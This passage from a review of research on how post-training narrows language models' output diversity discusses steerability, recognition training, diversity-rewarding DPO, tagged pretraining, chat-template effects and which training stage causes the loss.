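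The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 copies. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of those on other topics, for testing.

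These are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 copies. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows instructions to take either side.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model is steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model can tell which answer fits which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

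Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 updates. It dropped about as much for work and family as for the other topics, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just the answers to particular questions.

Preference optimization had similar effects. With RLHF, Llama chose the rewarded side by default on 52% of questions when the KL penalty weight β was 0.2, and on 92% when it was 0.001. Steerability also fell faster under weaker penalties. Disagreement among the raters made surprisingly little difference. With the weakest penalty, preferences split 75 to 25 produced as much default collapse as unanimous ones.

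The DPO results, from GPT-4.1 mini, are the most useful for judging whether range is lost. Default responses collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. Tests that used only plain requests would show all these models to be about equally narrow, even though some could still argue the other side when asked and others mostly could not.

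The multiple-choice format exaggerates the loss, however. Late in SFT, the Llama models picked the trained answer on almost every question, whichever side the prompt told them to take. When asked to answer in their own words instead of choosing from options, they still followed the instruction to some extent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, answers on the untrained side averaged 4.89, compared with 6.28 before training. That part of the range was suppressed, since changing the question format was enough to reach it. Free-text steerability also fell during RLHF, but a weaker penalty did not make the fall worse.

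### Recognition training

A model that ignores an instruction may still be able to identify the answer that fits it, or it may have lost that ability. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing one side and asking the model which of the two answers expressed it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this test. On a smaller group, it identified the right answer but did not give it when told to.

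The collapsed Llama models were then trained only on recognition questions. The full training took 2,628 to 3,048 updates, but recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a small number of them. The default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. The one clear exception was a copy whose preference for the trained side dropped to 35%.

Steerability reached 97% on new questions about the topics in the training data, compared with 94% on work and 93% on family. The transfer ratio is therefore about 0.95, which strongly suggests that the range was latent. The improvement also carried over to free text, where the models followed instructions slightly better than before any of the training, although 13% of their answers were unusable.

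The experiment's design weakens this result somewhat. Dierking and colleagues caution that their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks. In half of the recognition tasks, the correct output was also the answer that the earlier training had made unlikely. Although work and family were new settings, each copy practised recognition on the same value it was later tested on. A stricter experiment would train recognition on attitudes to hierarchy and test steerability on attitudes to risk.

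Some scores also rose above their starting point. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% after one-sided training, then rose to 66% after recognition training. Recognition training must therefore have added 20 points of steerability beyond what it restored.

It is also unclear how much this tells us about creative writing. The multiple-choice prompt contains both answers to a question about values, whereas a request for a story lists no options. The closest equivalent to steering would be to ask for a specific plot, such as a mystery about a forged will, which tuned models can usually write. Their stories lack variety by default, when nobody names a plot, and recognition training left the default almost unchanged. Learning to tell a heist from a ghost story might help a model write either one on request, but it could still produce similar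 stories when the prompt is only "Write a story."

### Training a tuned model to vary its answers

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tried to widen the default itself, and they measured the base models for comparison. Their method, ReDiPO, uses ordinary DPO but chooses the pairs of answers differently. For each prompt, the base model and the tuned model write 16 answers each. The tuned model then rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the content, and filters remove unsafe and poor answers. Each remaining answer *r* gets a score for how far it is from its nearest neighbour among the other answers to the prompt:

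$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

The method pairs answers that a reward model rates about equally and marks the one with the higher *D* as preferred. Training thus rewards the less usual answer when the two are about equally good.

The prompts came from a general collection of questions, brainstorming requests and creative-writing tasks. Depending on the model, the final data contained 16,000 to 31,000 pairs from 1,900 to 3,500 prompts, and training took 1,000 to 1,950 steps. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each run took at most about five hours on one GPU.

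The table shows how many different answers the models gave in ten attempts at each *NoveltyBench* prompt. The last column gives the share of the gap between the tuned model and its base model that retraining closed.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, told to be unusual | Retrained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 3.75 | 6.00 | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 6.34 | 7.43 | 72% |
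| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 5.21 | 7.42 | 62% |

These gains are large for so little training. Scores on most tests of general ability changed only slightly, although Llama became worse at following exact instructions. The true share recovered may be higher, because a base model's incoherent answers also count as different from one another. Training for the same number of steps with ordinary DPO did not help, and it reduced Llama's count to 3.67.

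Samuel and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot produce this variety, but their evidence is thin. They tried three standing instructions to be original, a kind of prompt that had already done poorly in *NoveltyBench*, and they didn't ask for a list. Some of the variety they count as restored by training may therefore have been suppressed and recoverable with a better prompt.

Retraining increased variety even on prompts that were not in the training set, which supports the view that the range was suppressed rather than lost. The tuned Llama model answered boxing eight out of ten times when asked to name a combat sport. The retrained model answered boxing four times and otherwise named wrestling, karate, judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Information about these sports was almost certainly in the model before retraining.

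The evidence is less clear for invented content, because the training data contained the base model's ideas. In an experiment with OLMo, when the researchers paired answers at random from the same filtered collection, the count was 5.76, barely above the tuned model's 5.57. Training on the base model's answers was therefore not enough, and the gain depended on preferring the unusual ones. But the researchers did not try the method without the base model's answers, so the tuned model may still have needed some ideas from outside.

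When prompted for a monster for a game set underground, the tuned Qwen model kept describing the translucent spirit of a lost child, with names such as Glimmermaw and Hollow Glimmer. After retraining, its ten monsters included a watcher made of broken glass and a spider that feeds on fading memories, but seven of the ten still had "Glimmer" or "Gloom" in their names. The base model's monsters had included a wyrm, golems and a lich, none of which came back. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but retraining seems to have made the model vary its usual idea more than it restored the old range.

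In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tested their method for restoring range on stories. They had a base model and its tuned version write texts together. The tuned model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words, and the base model took over where many words were plausible. Special markers identified the base model's passages. They then trained the tuned model on 12,000 of these texts, written for 4,000 general writing prompts, and it learned to insert the markers when it wrote alone.

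On a separate set of story prompts, the semantic diversity of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.309 to 0.458 and its Vendi score from 2.9 to 4.7. The share of proper names that were unique across all the stories rose from 12% to 25%. But relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, so some of the new variety may come from off-topic stories. Qwen3 8B's Vendi score also rose, but its score on one of the two embedding measures fell.

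When people compared sets of five stories, they judged the retrained Llama model more creative in 70.3% of cases. They judged its stories more diverse in only 57.4%, which was not statistically significant.

Two further results point in opposite directions on whether the range was latent. With equal amounts of data, general writing examples improved story diversity more than examples from the story dataset did, which suggests the model wasn't simply learning plots from its training texts. But diversity was still rising at 12,000 examples. If training were only restoring a suppressed ability, the gains should level off sooner, so the steady improvement looks more like learning. The study reports no scores for the base models, so it can't show how much of the original gap the training closed.

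### Learning variety from human examples

Instruction tuning on varied human answers can also make a model's output more varied. Skobelev and colleagues' theory predicts that a model's variety approaches that of its training examples. They tested this with four small chat models and answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and the model had to choose that person's answer. They measured how often two of the model's answers matched, and compared this with how often two real people from the same group agreed.

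Before training, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical repetition rate was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Training on very small datasets could increase repetition. The fourth model started out about as varied as people, but early in training on one survey, its answers matched one another more than twice as often as people's did.

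This repair is reliable and takes little training, but it fails the test for latent range. The researchers kept some respondents out of the training data but not the questions, so the model had seen human answers to every question it was evaluated on. It still had to generalize somewhat, since 3,000 examples could cover at most a sixth of the 18,270 combinations of question and group in the largest survey, but the training supplied the variety. A second experiment, on programs people had written for coding contests, has the same limitation because the same problems could appear in both training and testing. Neither experiment included stories or a comparison with the models before post-training.

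Whether instruction tuning widens or narrows a model's range therefore depends on the training examples. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) document narrowing in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They trained models on about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more topics wrote stories with more varied topics. With a standard set of instruction examples, variety fell as the amount of training data increased.

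This may explain why the problem gets worse as models grow. Springer and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories that begin "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and other features, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories in one conversation narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers think larger tuned models write less varied stories because they fit the instruction examples more closely and so copy the examples' narrow range more exactly.

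### Protecting the range in advance

Springer and colleagues' remedy starts in pretraining. Like Slocum and colleagues' changed objective, it prevents narrowing rather than repairing a finished model. Springer's team attaches short tags to each passage of the pretraining text, giving details such as its topic, location and characters, and the model learns to write the tags before the passage. Every example answer in instruction tuning also has tags, but the training loss skips them, so the model learns to write a good answer for a given set of tags without learning which tags are most common in the examples. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as Baghdad for the location, and then a story to match.

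In models with 2.5 billion parameters, the story-diversity score was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard instruction tuning and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags closed about 85% of the gap. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Using tags only in instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, gave scores close to those of standard tuning.

Springer and colleagues infer from this that instruction tuning alone cannot recover the protected range, even with tags. That is a fair conclusion about their own method, but some later training can help. Samuel and colleagues widened the range of finished models by rewarding variety directly.

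In a further test, the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without first writing the tags, and its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, almost as low as after standard tuning. The same weights gave narrow or varied stories depending on what the model wrote first, so most of this model's range was suppressed when the tags were missing. But its special training had protected that range, and ordinary chat models have not had that training. The experiment also used a small model, whereas the gap between base and tuned models was widest at about 70 billion parameters.

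## How much of the narrowness is already in the base model

Pretraining may already bias a model towards a few answers, and post-training may merely bring out that bias. If so, post-training removes less range than a comparison of the tuned model with its base model suggests, because that comparison assumes the base model started out with a wide range. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) makes the most direct case for this view.

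They began with two sizes each of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, saved after every stage of post-training. Each saved version answered the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. After SFT alone, answers to the same query had an average similarity of 0.79 and 0.81 in the two Olmo models, and 0.71 and 0.73 in the two Tulu models. By the end of post-training, the average was between 0.81 and 0.84 in all four models. The queries with the most uniform answers after SFT were mostly still the most uniform at the end, so at least part of the pattern existed before preference optimization.

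The Olmo figures support this better than the Tulu figures. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 on these queries, so the Tulu models may still have given quite different answers after SFT. The comparison also leaves out the base models.

### Teaching the format without the answer

To find out where the favourite answers come from, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]" to teach the model the format. None concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

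The trained model still repeated certain images. It most often wrote that time is a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow, language a map and hope a compass. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its 100 metaphors. None of these images was in the metaphors the model had trained on, so its preference for them probably came from pretraining.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When it used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to 48–92%, compared with only 1–12% for the sixth most common image, such as time as a thief. The model did not pick up food images at all. After training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, it still wrote about rivers, even when the test request was the same as the one in training. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change this.

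Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is too strong, because seven copies are less than 1% of even this small training set. Karouzos and colleagues report that the instruction data for Olmo 3 contains about 2.2 million examples, many of them from GPT models. An image could easily appear seven times in that data. Fortier and colleagues also suggest that more varied instruction data might not solve the problem, but Skobelev and colleagues made narrow models more varied by training them on human survey answers.

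A few odd examples can apparently weaken a favourite metaphor without replacing it, an effect the conclusion leaves out. When the researchers repeated the experiment and updated all of the model's weights, photographs fell from 79% to 32% of the nostalgia metaphors after the food examples were added. The other four favourites also became less common, although no food images appeared.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports a common answer that seems to come from instruction tuning. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave this answer in 199 attempts, which puts its probability below about 1.5%. After SFT, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contain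 the word.

Most of the other favourites do come from pretraining. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers across all the models and checked how base models ranked them. The base models put the overall favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of the total probability of these answers from 44% to 58%. Post-training mostly kept the base model's ranking and concentrated probability at the top of it, much as the typicality-bias formula predicts.

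The sharpening was still large. Based on the entropy of Olmo's answers, 20 attempts gave the equivalent of about nine different answers in the base model and about two after all of post-training. Some of the nine were probably not real answers, because Parikh had the base model simply continue the text.

Word frequency does not fully explain these favourites. The favourite was the word people use most often, among the models' answers, in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have received 12% of the answers on average, but they received 63%. People's answers also vary more. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree but only 31% of American students' first answers in an earlier survey.

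### Base models that answer like assistants

If the narrowness comes from pretraining, a prompt should be able to expose it without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models, using prompts that ended in "time is" or the equivalent for another topic. With a plain introduction, the models produced varied metaphors, including time as a rubber band and time as a worm. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." before the same introduction made the answers much more uniform. The table shows each model's most common image with this opening.

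| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a base model can be as narrow as a tuned one. The researchers changed no weights, and the added words suggest no image. Base Llama's favourites averaged 44% of its answers, slightly more than the 39% after instruction tuning. Anyone comparing the two models under this prompt would conclude that tuning had removed nothing.

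Time is an extreme case, however, and the favourites for the other topics are much weaker. Llama's favourites also changed for three of the five topics after instruction tuning, so the tuning did more than expose a fixed set of preferences. Some of the variety under the plain prompt may come from messy answers, because the software often had trouble finding the image in them.

The opening phrase is also typical of chatbots, whose output now appears in pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may need less prompting to converge because it was trained on more such text. Some of the narrowness in recent base models could therefore come from earlier tuned models.

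The experiments cover only five topics and one task, and the instruction tuning used a single base model. Unlike a metaphor about time, a request for a story usually has no famous answer, and the base model's advantage in diversity is much larger for stories. Karouzos and colleagues measured a drop in the diversity of Olmo 3's stories, from a Vendi score of 6.9 to about 2.6, though incoherent stories may have raised the first figure.

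Changing the prompt can also restore variety in a base model's answers. In another test, the researchers put three example metaphors before a request for a metaphor about time. With well-known examples, such as comparisons to a rollercoaster or a storm, 99% of the answers compared time to a river or a thief. With less conventional examples (a library, a garden and a kettle), rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the remaining answers used 26 other images. None of the example images dominated the answers, so the model was not just copying them.

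### Counting the branches

A chatbot-like opening may narrow the output because it makes each later word more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's complete outputs for prompt *x*, and *N* is their length in tokens. The exponential of *H* is the effective number of different texts, and *B* is the *N*th root of that number.

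Suppose a model names a character by choosing Elias or Mara and then Stone or Vale, with every choice equally likely. It can produce four names of two tokens each, so its branching factor is the square root of four, or 2. Another model might choose evenly among four first names and always give each one the same surname. Its branching factor is also 2, although it makes its only choice at the first token. The measure is an average, so it does not show where in a text the choices occur.

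Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on several tasks, including news and stories, with 50 outputs per prompt. The tuned models' branching factors, or effective numbers of choices for the next token, were typically two to five times lower. At the start of the output, the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over ten tokens, a factor of 12 gives about 62 billion effective openings, while 1.2 gives about six. Many of the 62 billion would be rewordings of one another, since the measure counts different wordings separately even when they mean the same thing.

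Yang and colleagues tested whether post-training creates predictable text or only leads the model to predictable text it could already write. The base version of Llama 3 70B answered a set of general requests, and the tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. It fell more slowly on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They take this as support for the idea that post-training steers a model towards stock words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model already had.

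The experiment does not fully separate style from content. The tuned model was used exactly where the base model had several options, so it may have determined some of the ideas as well as the tone. Fortier and colleagues' fixed phrase is a cleaner test, but of a narrower task. Neither experiment involved stories.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a text gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones, the branching factor rose sharply in both kinds of model and then generally fell again. A tuned model can therefore become less predictable again, though uncertainty about how to continue random text is different from creative range.

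### A different context, or a change in every context

A base model has learned from many kinds of text, and its answer depends on which kind the prompt resembles. One can write its probabilities as a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here *c* is a kind of text, such as a fiction anthology, a forum post or a chatbot's reply. Post-training might change only *p*(*c* | *x*), making *c* almost certain to be a chatbot's reply. The distributions for other kinds of text would then survive, and a prompt that set up one of those kinds would recover them. But post-training might also change *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), so that the model writes the same few stories for every kind of text.

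For example, suppose 10% of stories in anthologies and 0.1% of stories in chatbot replies are about train robberies. A base model that treats the two contexts as equally likely writes a train robbery story about 5% of the time. If post-training only makes the chatbot context nearly certain, the rate drops to about 0.1%, but a prompt that looks like part of an anthology raises it to 10%. If post-training has also made train robberies rare in the anthology context, the same prompt raises the rate much less.

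In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested how much context still matters after post-training. They used 15 random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number, and began the model's answer with one of 100 openings, ranging from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". For each opening, they collected 2,000 valid answers from every stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B.

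In the base models, the opening made a large difference. For a random digit, one opening led mostly to 7 and another to 1. After SFT, all the openings gave nearly the same distribution, which resembled one that a base model had produced with a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed distribution and compare the change to a liquid crystallizing around a seed crystal. They measure it with the ratio

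$$r_d = \frac{\max_{i \in \text{SFT}} d(\text{seed}, i)}{\max_{j \in \text{base}} d(\text{seed}, j)}$$

where *d* is the mean squared difference between two distributions. A low ratio means that every distribution after SFT is close to the seed, while at least one base distribution is far from it. The ratio dropped sharply after SFT. Later training concentrated more probability on the seed's main answers, to about 1.4 times the base level in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tulu 3.

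The results show convincingly that the openings stopped mattering. The evidence for the seed is weaker, because the researchers chose it afterwards as the base distribution closest to the SFT results. Among 100 varied distributions, one may well be fairly close by chance, and the researchers do not report how close a chance match would be. A seed from one model family also predicted the tuned answers of the other, which makes pure chance less likely. But none of the 100 openings produced a usable seed for random colours or one-word metaphors about time, so the researchers could not trace the more creative answers back to a base model.

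Openings that used to lead to different distributions no longer do, so more than the choice of context seems to have changed. But every opening was part of an assistant's reply to the same kind of request, so a stronger test would remove all signs that the text is a chat.

### Taking away the chat format

Chat software puts every request into a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Tuned models are trained with these markers throughout post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. The table shows semantic diversity on two collections of story prompts, with ten stories per prompt.

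| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, no template | ROCStories, template | ROCStories, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template increased diversity in every case and doubled or nearly doubled the ROCStories scores of three models. Replacing the special markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the gain, as did asking for creativity inside the template. That request raised a small Llama model's ROCStories score from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction. Raising the temperature also added less variety with the template than without it.

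Any good new stories that a tuned model produces from the bare instruction, without its template, were suppressed rather than lost. But Yun and colleagues did not check the quality of the stories, and a tuned model may drift off task without its template, which would inflate the diversity scores. On 805 general requests, a reward model preferred answers written with the template. In a small model that the researchers tuned themselves, removing the template cut the score on a test of following exact instructions from 31% to 16%.

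The template does not seem to be the root cause of the narrowness. Yun and colleagues also tuned a model on the same data without a template and prompted it with bare instructions. On WritingPrompts, its diversity score was 0.53, while the template-trained model scored 0.55 without its template and 0.42 with it. On ROCStories and a third story collection, however, the model tuned without a template recovered less than a third of the diversity that the template-trained model gained from dropping its template. Training with a template seems to tie part of the narrowness to the template's markers, so that less of it appears in response to ordinary requests than after training without one.

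Changing the format doesn't always help much. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented Olmo 3's reasoning models from writing out their reasoning before answering, the diversity of the models' stories rose by only 0.046, about a seventh of the gap between these models and the base model. The researchers conclude that the narrowness is in the weights. This is compatible with the template results, because the weights also determine how strongly the markers affect a model.

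Changing the context can also replace one narrow set of answers with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name a fruit, the answers included only four different fruits. Asking for an unusual fruit raised the count to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

A tuned model's narrowness therefore depends on context, but less than a base model's does. Three unconventional examples moved a base model away from the river, while 100 different openings barely changed the tuned models' random choices. Removing the chat template has a larger effect, but most users of chat services cannot remove it because the company's software adds it to every message. Yun and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so it is unknown how much of the original range of stories returns without the template.

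## Which training stage did the damage

A chat model goes through two or three kinds of training after the base model, so comparing the base model with the final one does not show which kind made its answers less varied. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage. Researchers can send the same request to every checkpoint and see after which stage the answers become alike.

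Repeating this with a remedy, such as a list prompt, reveals more. If a stage makes ordinary answers less varied but leaves answers under the remedy as varied as before, it changed the model's default and left the variety within reach. If both become less varied, the remedy does not reach what the stage took away. Write $D_o$ for diversity under the ordinary request and $D_r$ for diversity under the remedy. The share of a stage's loss that the remedy gets around is

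$$1 - \frac{D_r(\text{before}) - D_r(\text{after})}{D_o(\text{before}) - D_o(\text{after})}$$

A share near 1 suggests that the stage only suppressed variety. A share near 0 leaves open whether the variety is latent or lost.

### Verbalized sampling after each stage

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, ran this test on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, which were trained from the Llama 3.1 base model. The models continued poems from a given opening. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for semantic diversity. When asked directly for one poem, the models scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 30% after every stage, including RLVR.

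DPO reduced diversity by 10 points for direct answers and by almost nothing for verbalized ones, so the verbalized prompt avoided nearly all of that loss. The calculation for SFT is rougher because the study gives the base model a single reference level, 45.4%, instead of a score for each prompt. If that level holds for both prompts, SFT reduced diversity by 24.6 points for direct answers and about 15 for verbalized ones, so the verbalized prompt avoided a little over a third of the SFT loss. The remaining 15 points, a third of the base model's diversity, are missing from SFT onward.

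These figures suggest that preference optimization mostly suppressed variety, while instruction tuning caused a loss that this prompt could not fully undo. About 70% of the fall in variety under direct prompting came before the Tulu model had trained on any preference data, which fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' theory that raters' preference for typical text reduces variety.

The test covers one task and one model family, and both halves of the result have weaknesses. The base model's 45.4% may include poems that drifted into something else, in which case part of the drop of a third was not a loss of useful range. The flat 30% is calculated from pooled lists of five, so it could miss a growing overlap between lists. DPO may also have made the model better at following an unusual request, which would add new variety and mask a real loss.

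The result also depends on the exact prompt. Diversity held steady during training only with verbalized sampling. It fell with plain lists and with repeated requests for another poem in the same conversation.

Changing the task and the measure can change which stage looks responsible. When Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge rate stories from the same Tulu checkpoints, variety barely fell at SFT but fell by more than half at DPO.

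### Two training recipes for Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared models that went through the same stages with different data. The Allen Institute for AI trained two main versions of Olmo 3. The Think version, which reasons before it answers, began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version, which answers directly, learned from a broader mix that included answers by several GPT models. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. For a third group, RL-Zero, the institute skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

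The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks including summaries, mathematics and stories, generating 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much each training stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Version and task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
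| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |

On average, nearly all of the Think version's loss came at SFT, while the Instruct version lost a good part of its diversity at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects where the loss happens, so no one method is always the cause. Two teacher models that write similar answers give the student a narrow set to copy, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove.

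The contrast is much weaker for stories. Both versions lost about half their story diversity at SFT and less than a tenth at DPO. The large DPO losses in the Instruct version came mainly from news summaries, questions about what a program will output, some mathematics problems and a test of common misconceptions.

SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost much of its diversity, rather than from the base model. For stories, diversity scores were 0.540 for the base model, 0.240 after the first round of SFT, 0.276 after the second, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 at the end. The "−49" in the table therefore combines a large fall in the first round of SFT with a small recovery in the second.

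In that recovery, a second round of instruction tuning restored some of the diversity that the first had removed, typically 40% across all tasks but only 12% for stories. The second round used about 2.2 million examples, far too many to count as light retraining, so the model may have learned the extra variety from them. The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the data, because the starting points differed.

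### Reinforcement learning without the other stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and about 100% on stories, even though they were trained without a KL penalty to keep them near the base model. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not by itself reduce the diversity of fiction.

But the stories did not improve. An AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct versions. The rewards covered skills such as mathematics, programming and following exact instructions, but not creative writing, and training seems to have left the stories largely unchanged. RLHF uses a reward model that scores every kind of answer, including stories, so these results do not rule it out as a cause of the damage.

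The kind of reward made some difference to how much diversity models kept. Averaged over all tasks, models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their diversity, while one group rewarded for writing working programs kept 88%. A program that passes its tests gets the full reward even if it is ordinary, so training can converge on one reliable solution.

### How much of the loss was errors

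Some of the diversity that post-training removes is worth losing because it came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones. Any drop among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest of the drop comes from errors disappearing.

Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the diversity loss on a test of following exact instructions and 57 to 64% on mathematics. It accounted for 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The same drop in a diversity score can therefore reflect very different amounts of real narrowing, depending on the task.

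Stories can't be divided this way because they have no correct answers, but the base model's text gives some reason to think that errors matter in stories too. Its stories scored only 0.23 on a lexical measure that counts distinct runs of words, adjusted for length, compared with about 0.80 for the finished versions. Sixteen varied and well-written stories should not share so many phrases. The base model may often have repeated itself, which language models tend to do at low temperatures, and the study used 0.6. So its high semantic score might reflect a good deal of bad text. The RL-Zero models had similarly low lexical scores, so their 100% may be inflated in the same way.

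### What skipping the reasoning can show

Karouzos and colleagues go further and argue that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning that no change in how people use a finished model will solve it. Their evidence is that making the Think models answer without reasoning first barely raised the diversity of their stories.

The paper reports no recovery on any task, but its summarization scores show some. With reasoning turned off, the finished Think model's diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, which closed 69% of the gap with the base model. But quality fell sharply. The AI judge preferred the model's news summaries to human-written reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Much of the extra diversity may therefore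 come from poor summaries, which is a reason to discount the recovery but not to report that none occurred.

The larger problem is that the experiment tried only one change, skipping the reasoning step. The researchers did not ask for lists, use verbalized sampling, steer the activations or remove the chat template. Even if the collapse is in the weights, a different prompt may get around it. On the Tulu poems after DPO, verbalized sampling produced nearly three times the diversity of direct requests. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that skipping the reasoning step is a poor way to get varied stories from a reasoning model.

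### Continuing other people's stories

Even a single set of checkpoints can implicate two different stages in the loss of diversity. Li and colleagues studied four checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They gave each model the first part of a published story and asked it to write the rest, five times from each of four points in the story. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a series of writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

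They used embeddings designed to capture style and ignore content, and measured variation in two ways. One is how much the continuations of different stories differ from one another. The other is how much the five attempts at the same continuation differ. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Checkpoint | Across stories (human writers = 1) | Between attempts (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
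| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

Variation across stories collapsed at SFT, while variation between attempts fell mostly at DPO. Variation between attempts more closely reflects what a model writes when many people send it the same request. SFT removed 17% of that variation, and DPO removed about half of what remained.

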